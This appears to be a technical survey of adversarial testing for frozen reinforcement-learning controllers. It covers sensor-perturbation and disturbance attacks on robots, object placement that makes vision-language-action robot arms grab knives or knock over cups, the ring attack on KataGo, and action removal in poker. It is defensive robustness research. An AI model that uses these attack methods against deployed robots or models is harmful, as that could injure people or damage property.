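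### Designs with and without access to the controller's weights

For step 5, the training program must work out how a small change in d would change the critic's output. A push is an input to the critic, so the critic's own gradient is enough. A false reading affects the return only through the controller's action, so the gradient has to pass through the controller's network as well:

∂Q/∂d = (∂Q/∂a) · (∂a/∂d)

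Computing the second factor requires the controller's weights (white-box access). Schott and colleagues consider gradient attacks the greatest threat to a neural network whose weights are known. In a black-box attack, testers can only run the controller, so the adversary tries random disturbances and makes those followed by low returns more likely. The designs below differ in the access they need and in whether they account for effects beyond the current step.

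**Robust Sarsa**, from the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues, is a white-box attack with two stages. Its designers first run the frozen controller without interference and train a new critic for it. They do not use the critic from the controller's own training, which may be inaccurate and which some training algorithms do not provide in the right form. The new critic minimises

[ r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]² + λ · max over â near a of [ Q(s,â) − Q(s,a) ]²

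The first term is the ordinary Bellman error. The second penalises a critic whose output changes sharply when the action barely changes, because a false dip of this kind would send the attack in the wrong direction. In the second stage, the attack starts from the true state s⁰ at each time step and alters the reading in K small steps, keeping it within the allowed set:

s^(k+1) = s^k − η ∇ Q(s⁰, π(s^k))

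The true state s⁰ stays in the first argument throughout. An earlier attack put the altered reading there, so it scored each action in a state the robot was not in.

On a simulated two-legged walker, an attack using a critic from the controller's training lowered the controller's average return only from 4,620 to 4,589. Robust Sarsa, which uses a better critic, lowered it to 914. Robust Sarsa is still a one-step attack, because its critic estimates the value of an undisturbed controller.

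Sun and colleagues use the name **SA-RL** for the 2021 method of Zhang and colleagues, a black-box attack that treats the controller as part of the environment. It rewards the adversary with −r and trains it with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes a policy in small steps. The adversary plans over the whole episode. On the Ant, it lowered the controller's average return from 5,687 to −872, while Robust Sarsa lowered it to 268. The return is negative because the robot walked backward. Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when they describe the trained adversary, since a neural network only approximates the solution to the second Bellman equation.

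SA-RL's adversary must output one number for every sensor reading. The Ant has 111 readings, but a video-game screen has thousands of pixels, so finding a harmful image by trial and error is impractical.

**PA-AD**, the method that Sun and colleagues propose, searches a much smaller space. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, and a false image can do harm only by changing the controller's probabilities of choosing them. PA-AD splits the adversary into a "director", which learns by reinforcement learning, and an "actor", which is a fixed optimisation procedure. At each time step:

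1. The director proposes a direction, meaning which action probabilities should rise and which should fall.
2. The actor uses the controller's gradients to find the allowed image that moves the probabilities as far as possible in that direction.
3. The controller acts on the false image, and the director receives −r.

Sun and colleagues proved that at least one strongest adversary always pushes the probabilities as far as the limit allows in some direction. The director can therefore search over directions alone and still find a strongest adversary, provided the actor finds the furthest point, which a gradient search through a neural network does not guarantee. The method needs white-box access, although testers could build the attack on one controller and try it on another whose weights they do not have.

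**The Minimax Exploiter** uses the controller's own value estimates as a source of reward. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, developed it for video games in which developers train a main agent alongside "exploiters", each of which learns to beat one frozen copy of the main agent. Often the only reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so an exploiter gets no feedback on its first move until the game is over. The main agent, however, has a critic Q_main. If that critic gives a low value to the position after the exploiter's move, the move was probably a good one. The exploiter's reward is

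r − λγ · max over a of Q_main(s′,a)

where r is the exploiter's reward from the game, and the second term is zero once the game ends. Bairamian and colleagues also subtract a constant so that the extra term is never positive. Otherwise the exploiter might earn more by repeating a favourable cycle of moves than by winning.

The main agent's estimates are based on its training opponents, so they are inaccurate for games against the exploiter, which is a new opponent. The weight λ is therefore small: 0.1 in tic-tac-toe, 0.01 in Connect 4 and 0.005 in the Atari game Boxing. Bairamian and colleagues also tested a pure one-step attack by setting λ to 1 and giving the exploiter no look-ahead of its own. In the two board games, the opponent was a search program, which also supplied the evaluations. The one-step exploiter did as well as the full method in tic-tac-toe, where the evaluations were exact,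 but its score fell to about −0.75 in Connect 4, where the program looked only three moves ahead. The version with λ = 0.01 learned much faster than a standard algorithm.

In Boxing, the Minimax Exploiter learned better than an exploiter rewarded only for winning, but worse than one rewarded with a point for every punch it landed. Bairamian and colleagues also note that the Minimax Exploiter's modified reward does not guarantee the same optimal strategy as the original reward. Testers who use it should therefore score the finished adversary by the game's result.

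### One value function for both sides

All these adversaries try to lower the controller's return, so a second critic for the adversary may seem redundant. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, proved that it is. Let U^π(s) be the most that an adversary can earn against a fixed controller when its reward is −r:

U^π(s) = max over d of E[ −r + γU^π(s′) ]

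Multiplying both sides by −1 turns the maximum into a minimum and gives

−U^π(s) = min over d of E[ r + γ(−U^π(s′)) ]

This is the equation for W^π. It has only one solution, so U^π = −W^π. The adversary's value is thus the negative of the controller's value under attack, not of its ordinary value V^π. (In the search for starting states, the adversary does nothing after the episode begins, and from then on the two are equal.)

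The result holds only if the adversary's reward is exactly −r. If testers add a bonus for falls, the adversary and the controller no longer optimise the same quantity, so the adversary needs its own critic.

Nakanishi and colleagues prove the theorem for a softer kind of adversary. Instead of always choosing the worst reading, this adversary draws readings at random and pays a penalty for departing from a reference distribution p, such as uniform noise within the limit. With a common choice of penalty, and without the bonus for randomness that they add to the controller's objective, the best adversary has a simple formula:

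α(ŝ|s) ∝ p(ŝ|s) exp( −Q(s, π(ŝ)) / τ )

A large τ gives nearly random noise, and a small τ gives nearly the worst reading every time. The formula needs only the controller's critic under attack, so the adversary needs no separate training run. Nakanishi and colleagues use this to train robust controllers with about half as many simulator steps as the usual method, which alternates between training the controller and training the adversary.

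### Safety margins in robotics

A sum of rewards is an awkward measure of safety, because a robot can make up for a near-collision with good progress afterwards. Researchers on robot safety often use a margin function g(s) instead, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which becomes negative when the robot fails. The value of a state is then the smallest margin that the robot will reach at any later time. For a frozen controller whose next state is f(s, π(s), d), the worst-case version is

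W_g(s) = min{ g(s), min over d of W_g(f(s, π(s), d)) }

If W_g(s) is negative, some allowed sequence of disturbances causes a failure. If W_g(s) is 0.1 and g measures distance in metres, the worst sequence brings the robot within 10 cm of an obstacle.

When the controller is also learning, the inner part becomes max over a of min over d. *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses an equation of this type, known as an Isaacs equation, with an extra term for tasks in which the robot must also reach a target. Because the minimum is inside the maximum, the disturbance can depend on the action the controller has just chosen. This is one reason the critic takes both a and d as inputs.

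The best-known training method of this kind is ISAACS (Iterative Soft Adversarial Actor-Critic for Safety), which Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac introduced in 2022. It trains a controller and a disturbance policy together in simulation. Both use a critic Q(s,a,d) that estimates the safety margin, which the controller tries to raise and the disturbance policy tries to lower. The disturbance policy updates more often so that it can keep up with changes in the controller. The current policies also play against a leaderboard of opponents from earlier in the run, which discourages the cycles that joint training tends to produce.

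MAGICS builds on this scheme. In each round, the controller's parameters move up the gradient of the critic's estimate, and the disturbance's parameters move down it at a learning rate several times higher. The faster the disturbance adapts, the closer it stays to a best response to the current controller, almost as if the controller were frozen. MAGICS also updates the critic in a way that accounts for how both policies will change in response, whereas an ordinary critic update treats them as fixed. Wang and colleagues prove that the method converges if it starts close enough to a solution. In tests on a quadruped with 36 state variables, its controller was consistently more robust to tugging forces than one trained by a robust-training method that does not model the problem as a game.

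After joint training by either method, testers still need to freeze the final controller and train the adversary further against it.

### The least effort that causes a failure

So, Yu and Fan (2026), in *LEAP-CBF*, include that last stage in their method. They also replace the safety margin, because it measures clearance rather than resistance to disturbances. A robot that is moving away from a nearby obstacle has little clearance, yet it would take a strong disturbance to turn it around and make it crash. Their value is the smallest total effort with which an adversary can make the controller fail:

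E^π(s) = min over d of [ ℓ(d)Δt + E^π(s′) ], with E^π(s) = 0 if s is already a failure

Here ℓ(d) is the effort per second, for example the size of the disturbance or its square, and Δt is the length of a time step. If no sequence of disturbances can cause a failure from s, E^π(s) is infinite. By definition, no sequence with a total effort below E^π(s) can make the controller fail from s.

This also changes how testers limit the adversary. A per-step limit has to allow the strongest gust they expect, so the adversary can apply a gust that strong throughout the episode. A limit on total effort allows a strong gust only if it is brief. In a simulation of a robot moving through a crowd, controllers designed for small per-step limits were not safe enough, and those designed for large ones made too little progress. Controllers designed for a limit on total effort balanced safety and progress better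 than either.

The policy that the adversary attacks is a fallback, which takes over when the robot's ordinary controller gets into danger. Training has four stages.

1. Train an adversary to make the current fallback fail with as little total effort as possible.
2. Freeze the adversary's critic and train the fallback, in runs without disturbances, to avoid states from which little effort would cause a failure.
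3. Freeze the fallback and train the adversary again.
4. Run both policies without random exploration and refit the critic to the results.

The first two stages can be repeated, but So and colleagues needed to run them only once in all their experiments. Because the adversary is penalized for every disturbance, it could settle too early on doing nothing, so they keep its choices random during training. They also train two classifiers for the extreme cases. One identifies states in which the fallback fails without any disturbance, and they set the value of these states to zero. The other identifies states from which the adversary never succeeds, and they give these a large fixed value in place of infinity.

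A poorly trained adversary uses more effort than necessary to lower the controller's value or fails to lower it, which makes the controller look more robust than it is. The safety guarantee from So and colleagues applies to the exact value, and they acknowledge that it does not automatically apply to the learned estimate.

### Disturbances inside a learned simulator

The limits described so far have physical units, such as newtons of force or degrees of sensor error. Some robots now plan with a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of an action from camera images. It represents each situation as a list of numbers without a clear physical meaning. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) lets the disturbance change the model's prediction of what happens next. The danger is that the changed prediction could be an outcome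 that could never occur.

One example is a simulated car whose steering sometimes reverses without warning. Turning right near an obstacle is risky because the car may go left instead. Driving straight is safe because reversing a steering angle of zero changes nothing. But if the disturbance can shift the prediction to any nearby one, it can make the car swerve into the obstacle while driving straight, so a safe action looks dangerous.

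Seo and Bajcsy therefore allow only predictions that are close to the model's own and that resemble situations in its training data. They use recorded transitions to decide how close the predictions must be. They then train the robot's actions and the worst disturbance within this set against each other, in the same kind of game as ISAACS. On a real robot arm, a safety filter trained this way reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

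## What weaknesses have such adversaries found?

Adversaries trained against frozen controllers have made a competition-winning robot fall over on flat ground and beaten a Go program far stronger than any human. Both controllers had performed very well in ordinary use. The adversaries are often poor at the task in general.

### Four-legged robots

In 2024, Shi and colleagues attacked two controllers for a four-legged robot called ANYmal. They first tested the blind controller in simulation with four standard kinds of push: a constant random push, a new random push every two seconds, a maximum-strength push in a new random direction every two seconds, and a random impact lasting 0.2 seconds. The robot never fell in 1,000 trials, but a learned adversary with the same force limits made it fall every time.

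People did only slightly better than random pushes. Shi and colleagues invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to attack the same simulated robot with joysticks. Each volunteer had five minutes and could push the robot's body and change its commands for sideways movement and turning. Three made it fall. The robot stayed up for 4.0 seconds on average against the quickest of the three. It lasted 1.38 seconds against a trained adversary with similar limits (no joint readings, and only five new outputs a second).

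The harder target was a controller from the winning entry in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots in underground environments. This controller measures the height of the ground around it, and it rarely fails in the field. The adversary could use three kinds of disturbance:

- movement commands of up to 0.5 m/s, or 0.5 radians per second for turning
- errors of up to 3° in the robot's estimate of its own orientation
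- forces of up to 15 N on the feet.

Each of these could change by at most a tenth of its maximum per 0.02-second control step, so it took at least 0.2 seconds to go from zero to full strength.

Commands, sensor errors and pushes did not make the robot fall when applied alone, but any two together did, as did all three. A tester who tried each one separately would have concluded that the controller was safe at these strengths.

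Testers cannot reproduce the simulated foot forces accurately on hardware, so Shi and colleagues tried only the commands and orientation errors on the real robot. With errors of up to 3°, the attack destabilised the robot on flat ground, as it had in simulation. With the errors scaled down to 2°, the robot stayed up in both simulation and hardware. Motion-capture measurements on a flat indoor floor showed that the robot's own orientation estimate was sometimes off by close to 3°, and such errors tend to grow on uneven or slippery ground. To destabilise the robot in ordinary use, though, these errors would have to coincide with the wrong commands. The 2° result is limited evidence of robustness because it came from scaling down an existing attack, and a new adversary trained within the 2° limit might still make the robot fall.

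Adversaries trained by reinforcement learning tend to jump between the largest positive and largest negative disturbances, which real sensor errors seldom do. To make the attacks smoother, Shi and colleagues penalised the product of the norms of the adversary's weight matrices, which limits how much its output can change when its input changes slightly.

The adversary also learned to use the surroundings. On simulated stairs, it turned the robot toward the edge of a step before making it fall, while on flat ground it attacked at once. The turn does no damage by itself, so a one-step attack would probably not have included it.

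Many developers try to prevent such failures with domain randomisation, which varies the physics, noise and pushes at random during training. Shi and colleagues compared three versions of a controller with terrain measurements: a plain version trained without random pushes, a randomised version trained with random forces of up to 100 N that changed five times a second, and a fine-tuned version made by training the randomised one further against a learned adversary. They trained a separate adversary against each version and reduced the allowed force until the robot stayed up. The plain version fell at the smallest forces, the randomised version withstood more, and the fine-tuned version withstood the most, with the clearest benefit on uneven ground.

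Even so, an adversary limited to pushes of 100 N defeated the randomised version. That version had trained on pushes up to the same limit, but probably not on the sequences the adversary used.

Adversaries can also find weaknesses in controllers that don't use neural networks. In simulation, Shi and colleagues made a robot fall when it was using model predictive control, a traditional method that plans each movement with an explicit model of the physics. By changing the weights in the adversary's reward, they also obtained attacks that overloaded a knee motor or made the robot's body hit one of its front legs. Each training run tends to settle on one attack, so testers need several runs to get even a partial list of a controller's faults.

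### A humanoid attacked at a few critical moments

An adversary that disturbs the robot at every step may show that it can fall, but not which moments mattered. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, addressed this by charging the adversary for each step on which it attacks. It maximises

E[ Σ_t R(s_t, a_t) ] − λ Σ_t b_t

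where b_t is 1 if it attacks at step t and 0 if it does nothing. The reward R is high when the robot falls, tilts, rotates quickly or moves up or down quickly. A larger λ makes attacks more expensive, so the adversary saves them for the moments when they will do the most harm.

The target was the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. The adversary could falsify the robot's readings of its own body and its map of the terrain, alter the controller's actions, and change the gains and torques of the motors. It also received information from the simulator that the controller did not have, but Zhang and colleagues limited each disturbance to the same range as in their random tests, so the adversarial and random results are comparable. The table shows how often the robot completed its task.

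| Controller's training | Under random disturbances | Under the learned adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Without disturbances | 77.3% | 0% |
| With random disturbances | 94.4% | 0% |

Randomised training made the robot much better at coping with random disturbances and no better at coping with the adversary.

The timing of the attacks shows where the controller is weak. In one recorded episode, the adversary did nothing while the robot walked on flat ground, then attacked on a few time steps as the robot prepared to climb stairs, and the robot fell. The adversary attacked least often on flat ground and more often as the terrain got harder. It also attacked more often when the robot was imitating a dance than when the robot was imitating simple walking.

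Zhang and colleagues ran these attacks only in simulation, but ordinary trials on the physical robot revealed a similar weakness. The controller trained with random disturbances completed 9 of 20 attempts on stairs. It often tripped where one type of terrain met another, because the ridges there were too thin to appear reliably on its map.

An adversary that was not penalized for attacking was stronger overall, so the selective adversary does not show the controller's worst case. It is more useful for showing developers which part of the movement to look at.

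### Dangerous objects in front of a robot arm

Vision-language-action models are large neural networks that receive camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the cup and place it on the bowl", and output a robot's movements. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on household-style tasks with a robot arm. The adversary could add one object to the scene before the robot started. It could not change the instruction or the camera image, and did not need access to the model's weights. Like the 2018 search for dangerous starting poses, it chose only the episode's starting state.

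The adversary in this case is a search procedure, which works as follows.

1. Run the model on the original task and record the path of the gripper. Identify the regions where the gripper travels, grasps things or moves back and forth.
2. Choose a type of accident and a suitable object, and place the object in one of these regions.
3. Run the model again. If the accident happens, stop.
4. Otherwise, find the point x* on the new path where the gripper came closest to the object. If the aim is to make the robot grasp the object, use the nearest point where the gripper closed.
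5. Move the object a small distance α toward x*, and return to step 3.

If p_k is the object's position in round k, the update is

p_{k+1} = p_k + α (x* − p_k) / ‖x* − p_k‖

where α is normally one centimetre. If the new position is physically impossible, for example because two objects would overlap, the program halves α until the position is valid.

Within ten rounds, the search caused the chosen accident in 64.9% of cases for OpenVLA, the least capable model, and in 95.5% for π0.5, which had the highest rate. The rate also varied greatly by type of accident. Single-event accidents happened in more than 95% of cases on average, compared with 88.9% for accidents that require an event to happen repeatedly and 66.1% for those that require two events in a particular order.

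These rates overstate how reliably a finished scene causes an accident, because every round of the search gives the model another chance to fail. When Zhang and colleagues reran each scene on the model it was optimised for, a single run caused the accident 46% to 71% of the time, compared with 39% to 57% before any optimisation. Choosing the right region therefore accounts for most of the effect, and adjusting the exact position adds less. In a separate comparison, placing the object at random positions worked consistently worse, while turning it to a random angle made little difference.

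Better models had more accidents. OpenVLA completed 76.5% of the original tasks, and an improved version, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 97.1%. The search caused accidents with OpenVLA-OFT in 90.5% of cases, an increase of 25.6 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model that follows instructions better may also be more likely to behave unsafely. This is probably because a capable model moves to its target along a consistent path and hits anything on that path that it has not learned to go around. Most accidents happened while the model was completing the task or at least handling the right objects, and few happened when it had stopped functioning sensibly.

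The same weaknesses appeared on physical robot arms. Zhang and colleagues put a knife on the target object or placed cups along the arm's path, in tasks the models normally completed more than 90% of the time. They ran ten trials per task, and the robot picked up the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials.

### Simulated contests between humanoids

In 2019, Gleave and colleagues trained the best-known early example of an adversary that wins without being good at the game. They attacked controllers that another group had trained by self-play for contests between two simulated robots. Each controller received the position, speed and contact forces of its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. The adversary could only move its own body, and it received a reward only at the end of each contest.

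In the game where a runner must get past a blocker, an ordinary blocker stands up and tries to get in the way. The adversary falls to the ground at the start and lies in a contorted position, yet it wins far more often. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) also reports that the adversary never touches the runner.

To find out why this works, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's readings of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical starting position. This hid the blocker's movements from the runner.

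| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the runner that cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

A runner that cannot see its opponent does worse against a real blocker but is almost completely protected against the adversary. The adversary therefore wins through what the runner observes. The runner loses its balance or its way in response to the position of a body that is not blocking it.

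When playing goalkeeper, the adversary used the same approach, never standing up but putting its body in positions that made the kicker perform badly. That result is less striking because the kickers also lost 30% to 50% of those games to untrained opponents that moved at random or not at all.

In a sumo contest, where the first robot to fall loses, the adversary could not win by lying down, so it learned to kneel stably in the middle of the ring. One of the three controllers it faced fell over in 88% of contests while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the adversary won 62% and 45% of the time, less than ordinary opponents managed. The three controllers had learned the same game from different random starting points, so this kind of fault may come from one training run rather than from the training method.

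Gleave and colleagues also found that humanoids were much easier to exploit than simulated four-legged "ants" playing the same sumo game. A humanoid adversary has more joints than an ant, so it can manipulate more numbers in the other controller's input.

### The Go program KataGo

These humanoids were not especially good at their games, so it was unclear whether a much stronger controller would have similar faults. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) answered this by attacking KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

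In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, usually 19 by 19 points, and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The Go program KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate its chance of winning, then searches possible continuations using the network's output. The amount of search is measured in visits. With no search, KataGo plays like a top-100 European player, and with 4,096 visits per move it is much stronger than the best humans.

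The adversary could only make legal moves, but its designers could query KataGo's network during training. The adversary searches possible continuations before it moves. In this kind of search, a normal self-play program models its opponent as a copy of itself. Wang and colleagues changed the search so that the adversary's network chooses its moves and KataGo's network chooses the replies. The adversary can then plan for moves that KataGo would make but a sensible opponent would not.

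An untrained network would lose every game to KataGo and learn little, so training began against an early KataGo checkpoint with no exploration. Each time the adversary won often enough, it moved to a later checkpoint, and eventually to the final version with more and more visits. This sequence was necessary partly because checkpoints have different weaknesses, so an attack on one often fails against another.

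The first weakness Wang and colleagues found was technical. The adversary secured one corner of the board and scattered stones through the areas that KataGo controlled. Human players would normally treat these stones as dead, but under the computer rules used in KataGo's training, they stopped KataGo from scoring the areas around them. KataGo estimated that it was far ahead and passed. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game in its favor. It won 99.9% of games this way when KataGo did not search ahead, but the method stopped working once KataGo searched with even 32 visits.

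Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a new adversary, which found a much more serious weakness. The table gives this adversary's results against KataGo without the rule.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No exploration | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

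The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. At ten million visits, each move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware, so more search is not a practical defence. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo, far more than the robot attacks needed. But human amateurs beat the adversary, so it was not simply a better Go player than KataGo.

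The adversary slowly lures KataGo into forming a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds the group. KataGo does not respond to the threat. For most of the game, its network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the adversary captures the whole ring, when KataGo can no longer recover. The adversary's estimate changes much more gradually over the same moves. On boards smaller than 12 by 12, the adversary never set up the ring and never won.

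Researchers only partly understand why KataGo misjudges rings. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activations on pairs of positions that differ by a single stone, with a complete ring in one and a broken ring in the other. The activations were fairly similar up to the 25th layer, but a few channels differed sharply in the 26th. This indicates where the network handles rings, but not what goes wrong there.

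The weakness is simple enough for people to exploit. One member of the team, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to set up the ring without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He also won after giving the bot nine stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat practically any opponent. He beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when they used 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since used the ring to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

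The trained adversary did far worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Its search still modeled the opponent as KataGo, so it planned for the wrong replies. A person can adjust to the opponent's actual moves, and so could exploit the weakness in more programs than the adversary could. KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and later versions do much better against the original adversary.

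### Poker players with missing actions

An adversary can also attack a controller by removing actions it could have taken. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, did this to programs that had learned card games by self-play. Before each decision, the adversary could remove one of the player's legal actions, such as raising the bet. The player had no information about the adversary. In a robot, the equivalent would be a motor that fails only in certain situations.

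The main comparison uses Leduc poker, a small game with six cards, two betting rounds and three actions. Each state is an information state, which consists of everything the player can see at one point: its own card, the public card (if there is one yet) and the bets so far. With no actions removed, the player roughly broke even. A learned adversary that removed an action in about 65 of these states reduced the player's average return to −2.32 per hand, while removing actions at random in the same number of states reduced it to −1.03.

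Kujur explains the difference by the choice of states. If the adversary removes an option in state h, the player loses approximately

ρ(h) · [ Q(h, a*) − Q(h, a_f) ]

per hand, where ρ(h) is how often the state comes up, a* is the best action there, and a_f is the action the player takes once a* is gone. For instance, a state that comes up in 20% of hands and costs the player 2 chips each time is worth 0.4 chips a hand to the adversary. A state that costs 5 chips but comes up in 1% of hands is worth only 0.05. Removing options at random wastes many removals on states that are rare or in which the actions are about equally good.

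Results from Kuhn poker, an even smaller game, support this explanation. The player under attack has only six states. When the adversary could remove an action in just one of them, the learned choice reduced the player's return from −0.02 to −0.21, while a random choice had no measurable effect. When the adversary removed actions in all six states, it could no longer choose between states, and learned and random removals did almost equal damage (returns of −0.98 and −0.92).

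In Leduc poker, however, much of the gap between −2.32 and −1.03 probably comes from which action the adversary removes in each state, rather than from which states it picks. In another of Kujur's experiments with the same game, only about 70 to 74 states came up in play. If the same was true here, two sets of 65 states would have to overlap almost completely.

The player in this comparison was also not frozen. It and its opponent kept learning while the adversary removed actions, and the opponent may have learned to exploit the missing actions. When Kujur applied the removals only during testing, after learning had finished, the return fell to −0.58. This much smaller drop is more relevant to a controller whose parameters are fixed.

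A simple chase game shows why the removals have to depend on the state. The player tries to reach a goal on a five-by-five grid while a predator tries to intercept it. Without removals, the player's average return was 0.70. Permanently disabling the "up" move had no effect (0.71), because the player learned other routes. Random removals lowered the return to 0.04, and the learned adversary, which removed whichever move mattered most at each position, lowered it to −0.58.

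### What the exposed states have in common

Most of these states appear to be rare in the controller's training. KataGo learned from games against itself, so it saw few positions that neither side would normally play toward. Wang and colleagues suggest that this caused the passing blunder. Just before the end of those games, KataGo's prediction of the final score was off by about 220 points, while the adversary's network, which had the same general design, was off by about 2. Such networks can therefore judge these positions well if they have trained on them. In the humanoid contests, the adversary also produced patterns of activity in the runner's network that ordinary opponents did not. The removed poker actions are only a partial exception. The adversary does best in states that come up often, but the player's original training did not include the restriction on its choices.

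An unfamiliar state is dangerous only if the controller's learned response to it is wrong, and this may be true of very few unfamiliar states. Opponents that lie motionless or move at random are unfamiliar to a controller trained against skilled opponents, but they almost never won the running and sumo contests.

Reaching these weaknesses usually takes a particular sequence of moves or disturbances, which random or fixed behaviour almost never produces. The stairs attack on the four-legged robot needed a turn before the fall, and the Go adversary needs many moves to build its ring. Wang and colleagues tried several simple strategies against KataGo, including random moves, mirroring its moves, and playing in a spiral from the edge of the board. None worked well once KataGo used even four visits per move. Enthusiasts and professionals had played against KataGo and analysed games with it since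 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the ring weakness before their adversary did.

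## What does a pool of policies reveal that a single policy does not?

An adversary trained against one frozen controller learns the attack that hurts that controller most, but the attack may exploit a quirk of a single training run, as the sumo results suggested. An adversary trained against a pool of frozen policies may instead learn an attack that works on every policy in the pool, even if it isn't the most damaging attack on any of them.

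### Three controllers under three attacks

The table gives invented returns for three controllers under three attacks. Each controller would collect 10 if nothing disturbed it.

| Attack | Controller 1 | Controller 2 | Controller 3 | Average, equal weights | Average, 80% on controller 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left push | 2 | 9 | 9 | 6.67 | 3.4 |
| Right push | 9 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 8.4 |
| Slippery start | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.67 | 4.9 |

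The best response to controller 1 is the left push, which leaves it with 2. But a left push barely affects the other two controllers, so the best response to the equal-weight pool is the slippery start.

The best response depends on the pool's weights as well as its membership. Suppose the developers plan to release controller 1, so they give it 80% of the weight and the others 10% each. The left push is then the best response again, with an average of 3.4. In general, if controller 1 has weight w and the others share the rest equally, the left push averages 9 − 7w and the slippery start averages 4.5 + 0.5w. The two are equal at w = 0.6, so the left push beats the slippery start whenever controller 1 has more than 60% of the weight.

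Without controller 3, separate adversaries would find the left push for controller 1 and the right push for controller 2, but neither would find the slippery start. Against an equal pool of the two controllers, the left push averages 5.5, the right push 6 and the slippery start 5, so an adversary trained on the pool finds the slippery start, a weakness that both controllers share.

An adversary trained against the pool can also miss the worst case for a single controller. The best response to the pool leaves controller 1 with a return of 5, while a left push would leave it with 2. Testers who want the worst case for the controller they will release still need to train an adversary against that controller alone.

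### Three aims for the adversary

The average is only one of the things an adversary can try to lower. With J(π_k, α) for the return of pool member k under adversary α, and w_k for that member's weight, three possible aims are:

- lower the average: min over α of Σ_k w_k J(π_k, α)
- lower even the best-performing member: min over α of max over k of J(π_k, α)
- hit any one member as hard as possible: min over α of min over k of J(π_k, α).

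In the table, the slippery start is the best attack for lowering the average. It is also the best for lowering the maximum, because no controller gets more than 5 under it, while two controllers still get 9 under each push. The left push is the best attack against a single member.

Lowering the best-performing member's score is the most reliable way to find shared flaws, since an attack succeeds only if every member does badly. Lowering the average score usually favours shared flaws too, but a single disastrous result can outweigh the rest. If the left push reduced controller 1's score to −5 instead of 2, the equal-weight average would be 4.33, and the left push would rank above the slippery start even though controllers 2 and 3 still scored 9.

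An adversary trained to hurt one member of the pool as much as possible finds that member's individual flaws. The simplest method is to train a separate adversary against each member and keep the strongest. A single adversary trained only on the member it is currently hurting most may never learn anything about the others. Martin and Sandholm (2023) had a similar problem in *ApproxED*, with the roles reversed, when they trained several attackers against one strategy. In some games, when only the strongest attacker learned at each step, the rest never improved. They therefore let every attacker learn and weighted each by its rank, so that with three attackers the strongest counts three times as much as the weakest. Testers could weight the members of a pool by rank in the same way.

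Testers can also use an ordinary adversary to lower the performance of the best member, if they choose the weights well. By the minimax theorem, an adversary that may randomise among its attacks gets the same result by minimising the best member's performance as by minimising the average under the weights least favourable to the adversary. In the table, those weights are one half each on controllers 1 and 2 and zero on controller 3, which give a best response of 5. Testers can move toward such weights by repeatedly giving more weight to whichever members perform best against the adversary.

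If every policy in the pool gets a low return, the policies may share a fault, or the attack may be too strong for any controller to withstand.

### When the adversary does not know which policy it faces

So far each attack has been a single choice. In a longer episode, the adversary can watch how the controller behaves and work out which member of the pool it is probably facing.

Suppose the adversary faces controller 1 or controller 2 with equal probability, the floor is normal, and it can make one strong push. If it pushes at once, its best choice is left, for an average of 5.5. Now suppose it can first give the robot a light, harmless tap. Controller 1 recovers from a tap by stepping left 90% of the time, and controller 2 does so 10% of the time.

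If the robot steps left, there is a 90% chance that it is running controller 1, and a left push has an expected return of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 9 = 2.7. If it steps right, there is a 90% chance that it is running controller 2, and a right push has an expected return of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.6. Both outcomes of the tap are equally likely, so the plan averages 3.15. An adversary that kept its original 50–50 weights after the tap would always push left and average 5.5.

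This is why minimising a fixed average of the members' values is not optimal. The right weights change during the episode. If the adversary can see the controller's actions, its belief b(k) that it faces member k changes by Bayes' rule after each action a:

b′(k) = b(k) π_k(a|s) / Σ_j b(j) π_j(a|s)

The worst-case value depends on this belief as well as on the physical state:

W(s,b) = min over d of Σ_k b(k) Σ_a π_k(a|s) Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a,d) [ r(s,a,d) + γW(s′,b′) ]

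Because b′ appears on the right-hand side, the adversary can benefit from a tap that does no damage now if it leads to a more useful belief. In practice, we don't have to compute b, because an adversary with memory can learn to track it.

A low average from an adversary with memory is not evidence of a shared flaw. The tapping adversary reaches 3.15, well below the 5 that the slippery start would achieve against the same two controllers, but it uses two different attacks on two different faults. To check for a shared flaw, testers can record the disturbances from a successful episode and replay them on every other member of the pool.

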